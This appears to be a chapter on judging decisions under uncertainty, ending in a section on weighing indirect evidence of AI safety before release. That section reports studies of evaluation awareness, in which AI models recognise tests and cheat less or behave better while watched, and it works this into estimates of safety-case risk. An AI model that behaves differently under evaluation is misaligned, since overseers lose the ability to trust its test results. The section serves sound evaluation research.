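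### Tiny chances of vast outcomes

In the problem philosophers call *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed man asks a passer-by for her wallet and promises to return tomorrow with something worth vastly more. She thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that he is telling the truth. If the wallet is worth 100 and he promises 10¹⁵, handing it over has an expected value of 1,000, so it seems she should. If she thinks the chance is even lower, he can promise more.

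She can reasonably reply that a man who only wanted her wallet would say exactly the same thing. The deception probability is therefore close to 1, and his promise barely changes her estimate. A vast reward for keeping the wallet then seems about as likely as one for giving it up, and the two cancel, as the risks of dropping the pencil do. But they have to cancel almost exactly, because if the reward for giving it up is more likely by even one part in a trillion, expected value still favors giving it up.

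The correction for the optimizer's curse offers some protection too. If the error in an estimate is typically a thousand times the real spread of values, the estimate gets a weight of about one in a million, so an estimate of ten million lives saved shrinks to about ten. But this protection depends on the true values having a modest spread, and someone who believes that a few projects really could affect trillions of lives will reject that assumption.

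Some cases involve no trickster. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) discusses a donor who can spend $2,000 either on preventing one death from malaria for certain or on research that has a tiny chance of creating an astronomical number of happy lives. Expected value favours the research if the number of lives is large enough. Wilkinson calls this conclusion fanatical but argues that avoiding it is worse.

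One of his arguments uses a series of swaps that each look attractive. The first option saves one life for certain. Each swap replaces the current option with a gamble that has 99 percent of its chance of success but a thousand times its payoff. After about 2,750 swaps, the chance of saving anyone is one in a trillion. A donor who refuses to end up there must either reject at least one swap or accept each one while denying that the last gamble is better than the first option.

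Another argument is that limits on value have strange effects. Suppose each additional happy life counts for less as the total rises, so that no number of lives can outweigh everything else. Then the right choice of charity today could depend on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends a version of this argument against later objections.

The simplest way to keep tiny probabilities of extreme outcomes from dominating a decision is to ignore any probability below a cutoff, such as one in a million. But a company could then take 500,000 separate steps, each with a one in two million chance of causing a disaster, and ignore every one of those risks, even though the chance of at least one disaster would be about 22 percent. Adding the risks together before applying the cutoff solves this, but someone has to decide which risks to count together.

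Christian Tarsney takes a position between these two. According to a summary of his *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, he thinks rejecting all such gambles conflicts with extremely plausible principles, but he offers two modified versions of expected value to people who insist on doing so. He suggests that sceptics should instead regard the gambles as optional. This fits most people's intuitions, but it doesn't help a donor decide whether to take one.

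A cutoff of one in a million would also rule out some sensible precautions. Ord and colleagues put the chance of a large asteroid impact at about one in a billion per year. If an impact would kill all eight billion people alive, the expected loss is eight deaths a year, enough to justify paying some astronomers to watch the sky. Their estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, but they can improve it by counting asteroids and calculating orbits. The donor has no similar way to improve her estimate for the research, which could be wrong by a factor of a billion in either direction. Its expected value would then be wrong by the same factor.

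## Judging the decision after the outcome is known

After the raid, the commander and those judging him learn who was living in the compound, but this is only weak evidence of whether he chose well. If there was a 70 percent chance that it was the right household and the threshold for raiding was 60 percent, he was right to raid, even though three in ten such raids will find the wrong household.

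Suppose a reviewer thinks it equally likely that the analyst is sound or overconfident, where overconfident means that claims she puts at 70 percent come true only half the time. If the raid fails, the likelihood ratio in her favour is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6, and his confidence that she is sound falls from 50 to 38 percent. If it succeeds, the ratio is 1.4 and his confidence rises to 58 percent. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) makes the same point about a general who gives himself a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and then loses. The general may have judged badly or had bad luck, and the usual way to find out is to examine many estimates together.

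Ten estimates are too few to judge whether an analyst's probabilities are sound. An analyst whose claims at 70 percent come true only half the time still has a 17 percent chance of getting at least seven out of ten right. With a hundred independent estimates at 70 percent, a reviewer can call the analyst sound if more than 60 come true. This rule misjudges an analyst whose claims come true 70 percent of the time, or one whose claims come true half the time, only about one time in fifty.

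### Outcome bias

People judge decisions by single outcomes. This is *outcome bias* when they already know everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in five experiments in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). In the first, 20 students read about medical decisions and rated the thinking behind each one from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation for a 55-year-old man in pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it killed 8 percent of patients. The students read this case with one outcome and later with the opposite one.

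A physician might know things that a reader doesn't, so a later experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. Forty people used a scale from 30 to −30 to rate a man's choice between a certain $200 and an 80 percent chance of $300.

| Decision | Average rating after a good outcome | Average rating after a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Physician chooses the heart operation | 0.85 (patient recovers) | −0.05 (patient dies) |
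| Man takes the gamble | 7.5 (he wins $300) | −6.5 (he wins nothing) |
| Man takes the certain $200 | 15.1 (the gamble would have lost) | 9.3 (the gamble would have won) |

The man who took the $200 received the same money either way, but people thought less of his choice if the gamble would have paid more.

In the last experiment, 111 students said how willing they would be to let a classmate choose for them. The classmate had picked a deck of cards twice, and both students would win $20 each time the card was red. In one version, the classmate first drew from a deck with an unknown mixture of colours, then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck held fewer reds, but not after a red one. A classmate who switched after losing had therefore chosen better than one who switched after winning. Yet among students who saw the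 classmate win both times, 13 became more willing to hand over the choice and 1 became less willing. Among those who saw two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

The bias was often small. In the first experiment, the students gave equal ratings to almost half of the pairs of cases that differed only in outcome. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people online in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, and outcomes again affected the ratings.

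An outcome is legitimate evidence about a decision when the reviewer can't see what the decision-maker knew. Suppose half of all commanders raid when the chance of success is 80 percent, the other half raid when it is 40 percent, and both groups raid equally often. The first group's raids fail 20 percent of the time and the second group's 60 percent, so after a failed raid there is a 75 percent chance that the commander belongs to the second, reckless group. That is a good reason to open an inquiry. But once reviewers establish that he had good grounds for putting the chance of success at 80 percent, they should stop holding the failure against him.

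### Abbottabad and the Iranian desert

Pillar (2015), in *Presidential Judgment and Unpredictable Outcomes*, objected to journalists rating politicians by their advice on the bin Laden raid. Hillary Clinton had reportedly supported it and Joe Biden had not, so its success made her judgment look better than his. Pillar thought Obama deserved credit for taking the risk, and would have deserved the same credit if bin Laden had been elsewhere or the SEALs had ended up fighting Pakistani troops.

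Pillar compares the raid with Jimmy Carter's attempt in 1980 to rescue American hostages in Tehran. Helicopters broke down, two aircraft collided at a meeting point in the desert, and Carter later named the failure to free the hostages as the main reason he lost the next election. Pillar argues that if Obama deserves credit for a brave decision, Carter deserves comparable credit. This follows only if, given what each president knew, the two plans offered similar odds and payoffs. Carter's share of the blame also depends on how well he pressed his commanders on whether they had prepared thoroughly.

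Pillar excuses some failures, but he condemns George W. Bush's decision to invade Iraq because experts inside and outside government already understood the features of Iraqi politics and society that made the war so damaging. This is the right kind of criticism, but he made it twelve years after the invasion, when it was easy to see which experts had been right. It is strongest where the experts wrote down their warnings before the invasion.

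### The decision record

Memory is less reliable than a written record. Baron and Hershey describe experiments from 1975 in which Baruch Fischhoff told people how a story ended and asked them how likely that ending would have seemed to people who didn't know it. Their answers were higher than the probabilities that uninformed people actually gave. This *hindsight bias* affects the estimate of p, while outcome bias affects the judgment of the decision even when p is known. A reviewer may have both.

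The commander can protect himself, and the people who will learn from him, by writing down four things before the raid:

| Entry | What he writes | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 70 percent, with colleagues between 50 and 85 | Whether the evidence supported it |
| Threshold | 60 percent, from payoffs of +100 and −150 | Whether the payoffs were reasonable and he kept to them |
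| Options rejected | Another month of watching, which would probably leave p between 60 and 80 | Whether he missed a better plan |
| What would have changed his mind | A sighting of the target elsewhere, or anything else that took p below 60 percent | Whether anyone had such evidence |

The record can also show that a good outcome was lucky. Suppose the raid finds the target, but the commander had written down a p of 45 percent. On his own payoffs, the order had an expected value of 45 − 82.5 = −37.5, and giving him a medal would encourage the next officer to raid on the same odds.

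The probability should be a number, because readers who later try to infer one from words may substitute their own estimate. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, a commentary on an earlier comparison of the two, discusses how readers' inferences about the probabilities that report writers had meant closely tracked the readers' own forecasts.

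An officer who expects a review may tailor his records to it, for example by entering 61 percent whenever he wants to raid. A reviewer would find it hard to challenge one such entry but easier to challenge forty, because he could count how many of the claims were true.

### How accurate intelligence forecasts are

Comparing many of an analyst's claims with what happened tests her *calibration*. She is calibrated if about 70 percent of the claims she puts at 70 percent prove true, about 90 percent of those at 90, and so on. If 60 percent of the events in a set of forecasts happen, someone who answers "60 percent" every time is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which events are more likely. A good analyst also has to *discriminate*, by giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't.

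In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) measured both in 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts had given numerical probabilities in internal drafts, but not in the finished reports. Two outside experts determined what had happened.

The forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. Their average squared error, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, was 0.074. Using the overall rate of occurrence as the forecast for every event would have given an error of 0.24. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Few forecasts fell between 40 and 60 percent, where they would have been least useful.

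The analysts were underconfident, so events they called likely happened more often than they forecast. Mandel and Barnes found that raising the odds to the power of 2.2 corrected most of this. For example, a forecast of 75 percent, or odds of 3 to 1, becomes about 11 to 1, or 92 percent. The correction reduced the typical gap between forecasts and results from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. But Mandel and Barnes chose the power to fit these same forecasts, and they warn other agencies not to copy the correction without studying their own records.

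The sample also makes the analysts look somewhat better than they were. Mandel and Barnes left out the 16 percent of forecasts that used words such as "might" and had no number. They also left out about 20 percent of the numbered forecasts because the outcome was unclear. Analysts may be vaguer about the questions they know less about, so the missing forecasts may have been less accurate. Counting the unnumbered forecasts as 50 percent raised the average error to 0.097, which is still good. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 2,013 forecasts expressed in words and again found very good calibration with some underconfidence. The good calibration did not seem to be due to easy topics.

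Friedman found the opposite bias, overconfidence, in a much larger survey. In it, 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners made 63,130 estimates. Statements they considered 90 percent likely to be true were true only 58 percent of the time, and 96 percent of the participants would have done better if they had been less certain in every estimate.

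Friedman's officials gave quick, intuitive answers to survey questions, whereas the Canadian forecasts came from specialists who had to defend them to managers, often after consulting colleagues, and who were most cautious about the subjects that mattered most to policymakers. So a commander has reason to trust a reviewed estimate more than an opinion he asks for in a meeting. If his advisers were like Friedman's officials, claims they called 90 percent likely would be true less often than the 60 percent he requires. Friedman also found that two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence, so an agency could at least begin to correct the problem with little effort.

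### Whether numbers make officials act or wait

In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan because this offered "the best prospect for success". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, point out that the best chance may still not be worth taking, and McChrystal did not address in his report whether this one was. A reviewer could not check the phrase later either, because it is compatible with both victory and defeat.

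Officials who prefer such phrases also fear that leaders given numbers would act rashly. Friedman and colleagues tested this fear on 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people recruited online. Participants who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions than those who received them in words, and more willing to gather information first.

However, when participants had to produce the estimates themselves, they expressed more unjustified certainty in numbers than in words, especially if they were poor at estimating. Friedman's later survey found similar biases in both formats, so this problem may be smaller than it first appeared. The greater caution among readers helps officials who would otherwise have acted below their threshold, but it hurts those who are already above it and have nothing more to learn.

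### Israel, 1975

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman came to doubt that leaders use such numbers at all. In 1973 Israel's intelligence services had failed to foresee a war that killed more than 2,300 Israeli soldiers in three weeks. Early in 1975, while Henry Kissinger was trying to broker an agreement with Egypt, the Israeli foreign minister, Yigal Allon, wanted his own analysis of what would happen if the talks failed. Kahneman prepared it with Zvi Lanir, who led the ministry's research centre, and they describe the work in *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975* (Lanir and Kahneman, 2006). Interviewers asked 19 analysts, academics and ministry staff to estimate the probabilities of 22 events that might seriously worry a leader, such as a war with Syria, both if the talks succeeded and if they failed in various ways.

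The report was under 2,000 words long. Its readers were mostly indifferent to the probabilities. When the ministry's director-general saw how much failure would raise the chance of war with Syria, he remarked, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference." If such a war killed as many Israelis as the last one, the increase would mean about 230 expected deaths.

Michael Lewis retells the story in *The Undoing Project*, his book about Kahneman and Amos Tversky. According to a review in the London Review of Books, officials shrugged at a 10 percent chance of war. Lanir and Kahneman's version instead gives the increase in the chance of war, which is more useful for judging the decision because a successful negotiation could prevent only that increase. The review quotes Kahneman's conclusion: "No one ever made a decision because of a number. They need a story."

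This is one episode with two readers. Lanir and Kahneman gave the officials probabilities without thresholds because they thought it unrealistic to ask leaders to put values on wars and treaties. The director-general therefore had nothing to compare the 10 percent with. He might have answered differently if asked what concession he would make to avoid 230 deaths. Friedman and colleagues' participants also clearly responded to numbers, although they were answering a survey, which is easier than negotiating with Egypt.

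The numbers may not have deserved much attention anyway. Lanir and Kahneman reread the report three decades later and concluded that the experts had judged whether failed talks would directly cause each event, when they should have judged how likely each event would be if the talks failed. For instance, the experts thought failure would make war more likely but would not make the Jordanian or Saudi government more likely to fall, even though a war would have threatened both. To use invented numbers, if failure adds 10 percentage points to the chance of war and war adds 30 points to the chance that a government falls, the experts overlooked an increase of about 3 points. This omission may have been small, but the same error could affect every estimate in the report.

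Allon found the report unusually helpful because a few of its judgments and arguments surprised him and made him think harder. Lanir and Kahneman still defend a short list of critical events with probabilities and reasons. Experts would update the list regularly so that a leader could notice changes. Perhaps leaders do need a story, as Kahneman suggests, but they may look for a better one when a probability contradicts the one they believe.

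### A checklist for reviewers

The Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019) advises its staff to consider what people knew at the time of a decision before giving feedback on it. Ideally, someone who hasn't heard the outcome should answer the first five questions below. The decision-maker was unlucky if the decision passes but the result was bad, and lucky if it fails but the result was good.

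1. What did he know, and what else could he have learned in time at a reasonable cost?
2. Did the evidence support his probability, after allowing for copied reports and deception, and were the analysts' earlier estimates calibrated?
3. Was the probability above a threshold based on reasonable payoffs?
4. Did he compare the action with waiting and with safer plans?
5. Did he ask what would change his mind, and did he look for it?
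6. Would the reviewer reach the same verdict if the outcome had been the opposite?

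## What indirect evidence of an AI system's safety is worth

When a company considers releasing an AI system, the claim is "this system is safe enough for this use". Nobody can estimate the probability, p, that this claim is true until the company defines "safe enough" and "this use". For a coding assistant, "safe enough" might mean that it deletes a customer's files without permission in fewer than one task in 100,000. The same assistant could meet that standard and still be too dangerous to give to someone planning a cyberattack.

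Direct evidence would be a record of the system's behaviour in that use, which exists only after release. Until then the company has indirect evidence, usually published in a report called a system card. Anthropic's card for its model Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes tests of safeguards, honesty and dangerous capabilities, and an investigation of whether the model would sabotage its users' work. The developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes attacks by outside firms and a public contest to break the model's defences.

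| Evidence | What the developer observes | What it has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | The system fails at dangerous tasks | It could not do them with better instructions or tools |
| Behavioural and alignment tests | Its responses in situations that testers devised | It will respond the same way to real users |
| Expert attack on safeguards | Which attacks worked in the time available | Outsiders with more time will not find others |
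| Study of the model's internals | Activity that matches a known concept, such as deception | Nothing harmful is going on that researchers did not look for |
| Records of earlier use | How often an earlier model misbehaved | The new model and its users will resemble the old ones |

A capability test is better at showing danger than safety, because a system that fails a dangerous task may only have lacked the right instructions. The developer also needs to know in advance which result would worry it. In two trials of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished a biology or materials task in 16 hours without the model, but no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's second threshold for biological risk. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agrees with the decision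 but wants to know what score would have changed it.

Behavioural tests often measure how many harmful requests a system refuses. Reflection's model, Beam, refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 percent of harmless ones. Whether the other 11 percent of harmful requests make it unsafe depends on what its answers contained. Anthropic criticises such measures in a November 2026 paper, summarised by Business Standard. A model that refuses every question about suicide gets a high score but may leave a person in danger without help. Another may refuse a request at first and grant it after several follow-up questions. Anthropic therefore recommends simulating whole conversations and failing the model if any response is inappropriate.

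Experts who test a system's safeguards by attacking them search for failures instead of sampling ordinary use. If they find none in two weeks, the developer has evidence of how attackers with similar skills would do in the same time. If an outsider later finds a method that works and shares it, a failure that was rare in testing may suddenly become common.

Researchers who study a model's internals usually start with a concept such as refusal or deception and look for activity that matches it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of these methods need examples that people have already labelled, so they mainly find what people can already name. The paper also raises, as a possibility to investigate, that a model might use distinctions for which humans have no concept. If researchers search for deception and find none, they have evidence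 only about deception as they defined it.

### What a clean run of tests rules out

Suppose a system fails in a fraction r of its uses, and testers run n independent trials that resemble those uses. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − r)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still give a clean run 5 percent of the time, they solve:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − r is close to −r when the failure rate r is small. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound is 1 failure in 1,000 uses. A system that people use a million times a day could fail 1,000 times a day and still have had about a one in twenty chance of passing all 3,000 trials.

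The same run of 3,000 clean trials is 20 times as likely from a system that never fails as from one that fails once in 1,000 uses. But a system that fails once in 10,000 uses would produce such a run 74 percent of the time. The run favors a system that never fails over that one by a likelihood ratio of only 1.35, so it is weaker evidence about which of the two was tested than the drawn curtains were about the compound.

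The bound is higher if the trials aren't independent. If testers write 30 scenarios and reword each one 100 times, and the system responds the same way to every rewording of a scenario, they have 30 trials instead of 3,000 and a bound of about 10 percent. Missed failures also raise the bound. Developers often have another AI model grade the responses, and Business Standard notes that such a judge may pass a harmful answer because the answer includes a warning. If the judge detects only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

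The hardest condition to meet is that use must resemble the tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to meet it. The researchers took anonymised ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. They then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the rates with those after release. They wanted to detect any new kind of misbehaviour occurring in at least 0.003 percent of conversations. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a rate that low takes about 100,000 conversations without an instance of the misbehaviour.

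Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the forecasts got the direction of the change right 84 percent of the time. But for GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst forecast put one kind of cheating at 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated setting and the real one. Simulating more conversations would have made the estimate more precise but would not have corrected this error, because the setting would still have differed from the real one.

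### Models that can tell a test from real use

A system may also behave differently because it recognises a test. The ability to recognise tests is called *evaluation awareness*. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of 746 test and real transcripts and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies scored highest in its family.

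Those scores measure what a model can do when asked, not how often it thinks about tests unprompted. Some researchers count how often models mention a test in their written reasoning. Li and colleagues call this count a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

Recognising a test matters for safety only if it changes a model's behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran eight experiments on 37 open models. On the same kind of score, 24 of the models recognised tests better than chance, but the best reached only 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people. Training a model to follow instructions improved detection more than making it larger, and letting it reason at length made no reliable difference. Much of the skill was sensitivity to the prompt's format. When the researchers separated format from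 purpose, the best score fell to 0.62 and several good detectors dropped to chance.

In another experiment, 35 of the models received harmful requests with different framings. An AI judge counted how often they complied:

| Framing of the harmful request | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| Academic | 18.1% |
| Deceptive | 18.1% |
| "This is a real situation" | 12.2% |
| "A grader will assess your response" | 13.2% |

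The last two framings both made the models more cautious, perhaps because both suggest that the answer matters. If models simply behaved better under test, the two framings should have had opposite effects. Only 21 of the 140 comparisons of a single model's responses with and without a framing were statistically significant. Calling the situation hypothetical made some models less safe, and one complied 30 percentage points more often. In a separate experiment on one model, outright refusals fell from 16.5 to 10.7 percent when the task was hypothetical, but ambiguous answers, not compliance, replaced most of the lost refusals.

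Nayan and colleagues' results support the claim that wording can move a safety score in either direction, but not their stronger conclusion that test scores make models look safer than they are. One model became less safe when they altered its internal activity to make it treat prompts as tests, and safer when they altered it to make it treat prompts as real use. Most of the models they studied were small, and the largest commercial systems may behave differently.

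Anthropic tried a similar experiment on a much larger model. According to its system card, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the model's internal signs of test awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. This suggests that the ordinary tests had made the model look slightly better than it was.

Signs that models believe they are being tested have since become more common. In Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of transcripts contained internal signs that the model believed it was being tested and let this affect a choice. The figure was 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi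 discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reports more signs of awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

One outside test suggests how large the effect may be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, a task on which it could cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when an added line identified the task as part of a behaviour benchmark. The previous version's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The comparison covers one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

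Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports an OpenAI study of whether six models respected warnings. All six did worse in the test than in roughly comparable real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested much more often in the test than in real use, but what they thought the test measured seems to have mattered more. They succeeded 61 percent of the time when they guessed its purpose correctly, and 23 percent when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions, a belief that might well lead a model to mistake a genuine warning for a trick.

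Other findings are mixed too. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, one model acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 percent of the others. This correlation may not be causal, because an obviously dangerous task may both look like a test and be easier to refuse. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about testing had at most small effects on open models' answers.

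### The chance that a system that passed is unsafe

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its new system is unsafe. A safe system passes its test 99 percent of the time and an unsafe one passes by accident 1 percent of the time. If nothing else can produce a pass, the chance that a system that passed is unsafe is:

0.1 × 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.99) = 0.11 percent

An unsafe system may also pass because it recognises the test and behaves well during it. If the chance of this is d, the deception probability, then an unsafe system passes with probability d + (1 − d) × 0.01, which replaces the 0.01 in the calculation.

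| d | Chance that an unsafe system passes | Chance that a system that passed is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.11% |
| 0.05 | 6% | 0.66% |
| 0.2 | 21% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 10% |

With d = 0.2, the remaining risk is about 20 times as high as the test's accuracy suggests. Because the likelihood ratio of a pass can't exceed 1/d, a more accurate test would reduce the risk only slightly. If an unsafe system passed by accident only one time in a thousand, the risk would fall from 2.3 to 2.2 percent. Lowering d to 0.05 instead would cut it to 0.66 percent.

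These numbers are invented, and none of the studies above measures d. It is the product of three chances: that an unsafe system recognises the test, that it then behaves better, and that it does so reliably enough to pass. The research gives some support for putting the first chance high, but it helps much less with the second, partly because the studies disagree and partly because they describe models in general. A system that is unsafe because it pursues an aim its developers would oppose may have a reason to pass that most of the models in those studies lack, so a small average effect is weak evidence that d is small.

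The third chance depends on the pass mark. If a model cheats in 34 percent of ordinary runs but only 7 percent of runs it recognises as tests, the tests understate its cheating rate about fivefold. Over a hundred independent test runs, it would still almost certainly cheat at least once and so fail if no cheating were allowed, but it would usually pass if cheating were allowed in up to 10 percent of runs.

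A developer can justify a lower d with tests that the model can't recognise. Models showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often in the simulated conversations of Williams and colleagues as in real traffic. When Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than recent models had, Anthropic turned to a trial of internal use and to test environments that it believed the model could not distinguish from real use, as thezvi recounts in *Claude Opus 4.8*. Suppose a system that games the first test would fail an equally accurate disguised test nine times in ten. Passing both would then lower the risk from 2.3 to 0.23 percent. This estimate may not hold for the next model. OpenAI has warned, according to Infobae, that a setting one generation finds realistic may look artificial to the next.

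Evaluation awareness can also make a safe system fail, as OpenAI's study of warnings suggests. Suppose d is 0 and the system has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe before the test. If safe systems pass 99 percent of the time, a failure raises that chance to 92 percent. If they pass only 60 percent of the time because they misjudge what the test is for, a failure raises it to only 22 percent. A developer could use this argument to dismiss any bad result, so it should have evidence that safe models misread the test.

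### A probability for a whole safety case

A company has to combine all this evidence into one conclusion, and it can do so in a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to put a probability on part of a case about cyberattacks, using a safety engineering method called Assurance 2.0. Its users first check that the argument is logically sound and that strong evidence supports it. They then search for "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and decide whether any remaining doubts are tolerable. They assign probabilities only after these steps.

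Barrett and colleagues examined a claim that a company would detect a new kind of attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. Monitoring must detect the attack within one day, staff must revise the safety case within another five days, and the company must switch the system off within one more. Each step also relies on an assumption, such as that a successful shutdown drill represents what would happen in a real emergency. The claim further assumes that no time passes between the steps. It depends on all seven parts, the three steps and the four assumptions.

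Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to combine the parts. The *product* method multiplies their probabilities. The *sum of doubts* method adds up the chance that each part is wrong and subtracts the total from 1. With illustrative inputs, including 0.6 for the monitoring, the product was 0.2 and the sum of doubts came out below zero, which counts as no confidence. To reach 95 percent for the whole claim with equal confidence in every part, each part needs:

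- product: 0.95^(1/7) = 99.3 percent
- sum of doubts: 1 − 0.05/7 = 99.3 percent

A complete safety case has many more parts. With 70 parts, we would need to be about 99.93 percent confident in each. It is hard to see how anyone could be that confident that executives would switch off a profitable system within a day.

The product method assumes that the parts are independent, but the same team and budget may support the monitoring, the revision and the shutdown. If seven parts, each with a probability of 95 percent, always held or failed together, the whole claim would also have a probability of 95 percent, not the 70 percent that multiplication gives. The sum of doubts doesn't assume independence, although Barrett and colleagues say it does. The chance that at least one part fails can never exceed the sum of the parts' separate chances of failing, so 99.3 percent for each part guarantees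 at least 95 percent for the whole, if the inputs are right.

Both methods also treat every part as necessary, so a team that writes down more of its assumptions will get a lower number than a careless one. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a case could be stronger with several arguments for the same claim, if they are different enough not to fail together.

The inputs are the weakest point. Barrett and colleagues tested a way to get them from 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, each playing an expert such as an economist or a policy analyst. The copies gave probabilities, received a summary of one another's answers and revised their own for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities were more accurate than those of human forecasters on the website Metaculus. The panel then gave seven of eight possible defeaters of the cyber case probabilities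 between 62 and 73 percent. It gave the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around its training, 19 percent.

When the researchers repeated the procedure, the answers typically varied by only four to seven percentage points. This shows the method is reproducible, but 50 copies of one model may share the same mistakes, as two informants do when one has repeated the other's story. Doing well on general forecasting questions is also limited evidence that the panel can judge an unfamiliar technical risk.

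Bloomfield and Rushby, who created the method, say that its final numbers mean little by themselves and are more useful for comparing versions of an argument. Many safety practitioners are more sceptical. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical confidence and one had a positive view. The calculation is still useful because it shows which doubts reduce confidence most and makes a casual claim of 95 percent confidence hard to defend. Even a good score would not account for the chance of a flaw in the argument that nobody had noticed.

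### Evidence too weak to warrant a decision

Srivastava and Sah argue in *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) that organisations typically lack the evidence to decide confidently whether to use, pause or keep paying for an AI system. Under their rule, an organisation should take a decision only if its confidence that the evidence warrants that decision exceeds a threshold set in advance, which is higher where mistakes would do more harm. They distinguish this confidence from the probability that the system is safe, and compare it to proof "beyond reasonable doubt" in a criminal trial.

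Srivastava and Sah describe two hospitals that use the same diagnostic system and both report that it is 94 percent accurate. One introduced it through a randomised trial, recorded when doctors disagreed with it, and monitored its performance for changes. The other let doctors use it wherever they found it helpful and kept only the accuracy figure. Srivastava and Sah conclude that only the first hospital can defend a confident decision to use the system.

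The same figure can be stronger evidence in one case than in another, and a likelihood ratio already captures much of that difference. If doctors at the second hospital used the system mainly for easy cases, it could have scored 94 percent there even if it was poor at hard ones. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the system is good enough for every patient.

The rule is less helpful when no option reaches its threshold. In that case, Srivastava and Sah recommend gathering more evidence, adding safeguards or putting off the decision. But a hospital that puts off the decision must still treat today's patients with or without the system, and one of those choices may be much better given the hospital's current evidence. Comparing expected values would at least identify which. Srivastava and Sah also describe their confidence score as a concept, without saying how to measure it.

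Their argument is most persuasive as a reason to start collecting evidence early, because once every doctor uses the system, the second hospital can no longer find out how similar patients would have fared without it.

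## Deciding whether to release an AI system

A developer that has estimated how likely its system is to be safe still has to decide what to do with it, and usually has more options than releasing it or not. The developer can, for example, publish the system's *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone with enough computing power run the system.

| Option | Can the developer undo it? | What the developer learns |
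|---|---|---|
| Stop training | Yes, though it may lose time and a lead over rivals | Only what the unfinished model and earlier models can show |
| Use the system internally | Mostly, unless the system does damage outside the company or someone steals it | How it behaves in real work for expert staff |
| Release it to selected customers | It can cut off access, but can't take back what customers have already obtained | How it behaves for outsiders the developer trusts |
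| Release it to everyone as a service | As above, but many more people will have used it and come to depend on it | How it behaves for ordinary users and for attackers |
| Publish the weights | No, because copies spread and users can remove the safeguards | Whatever outsiders find and choose to report |

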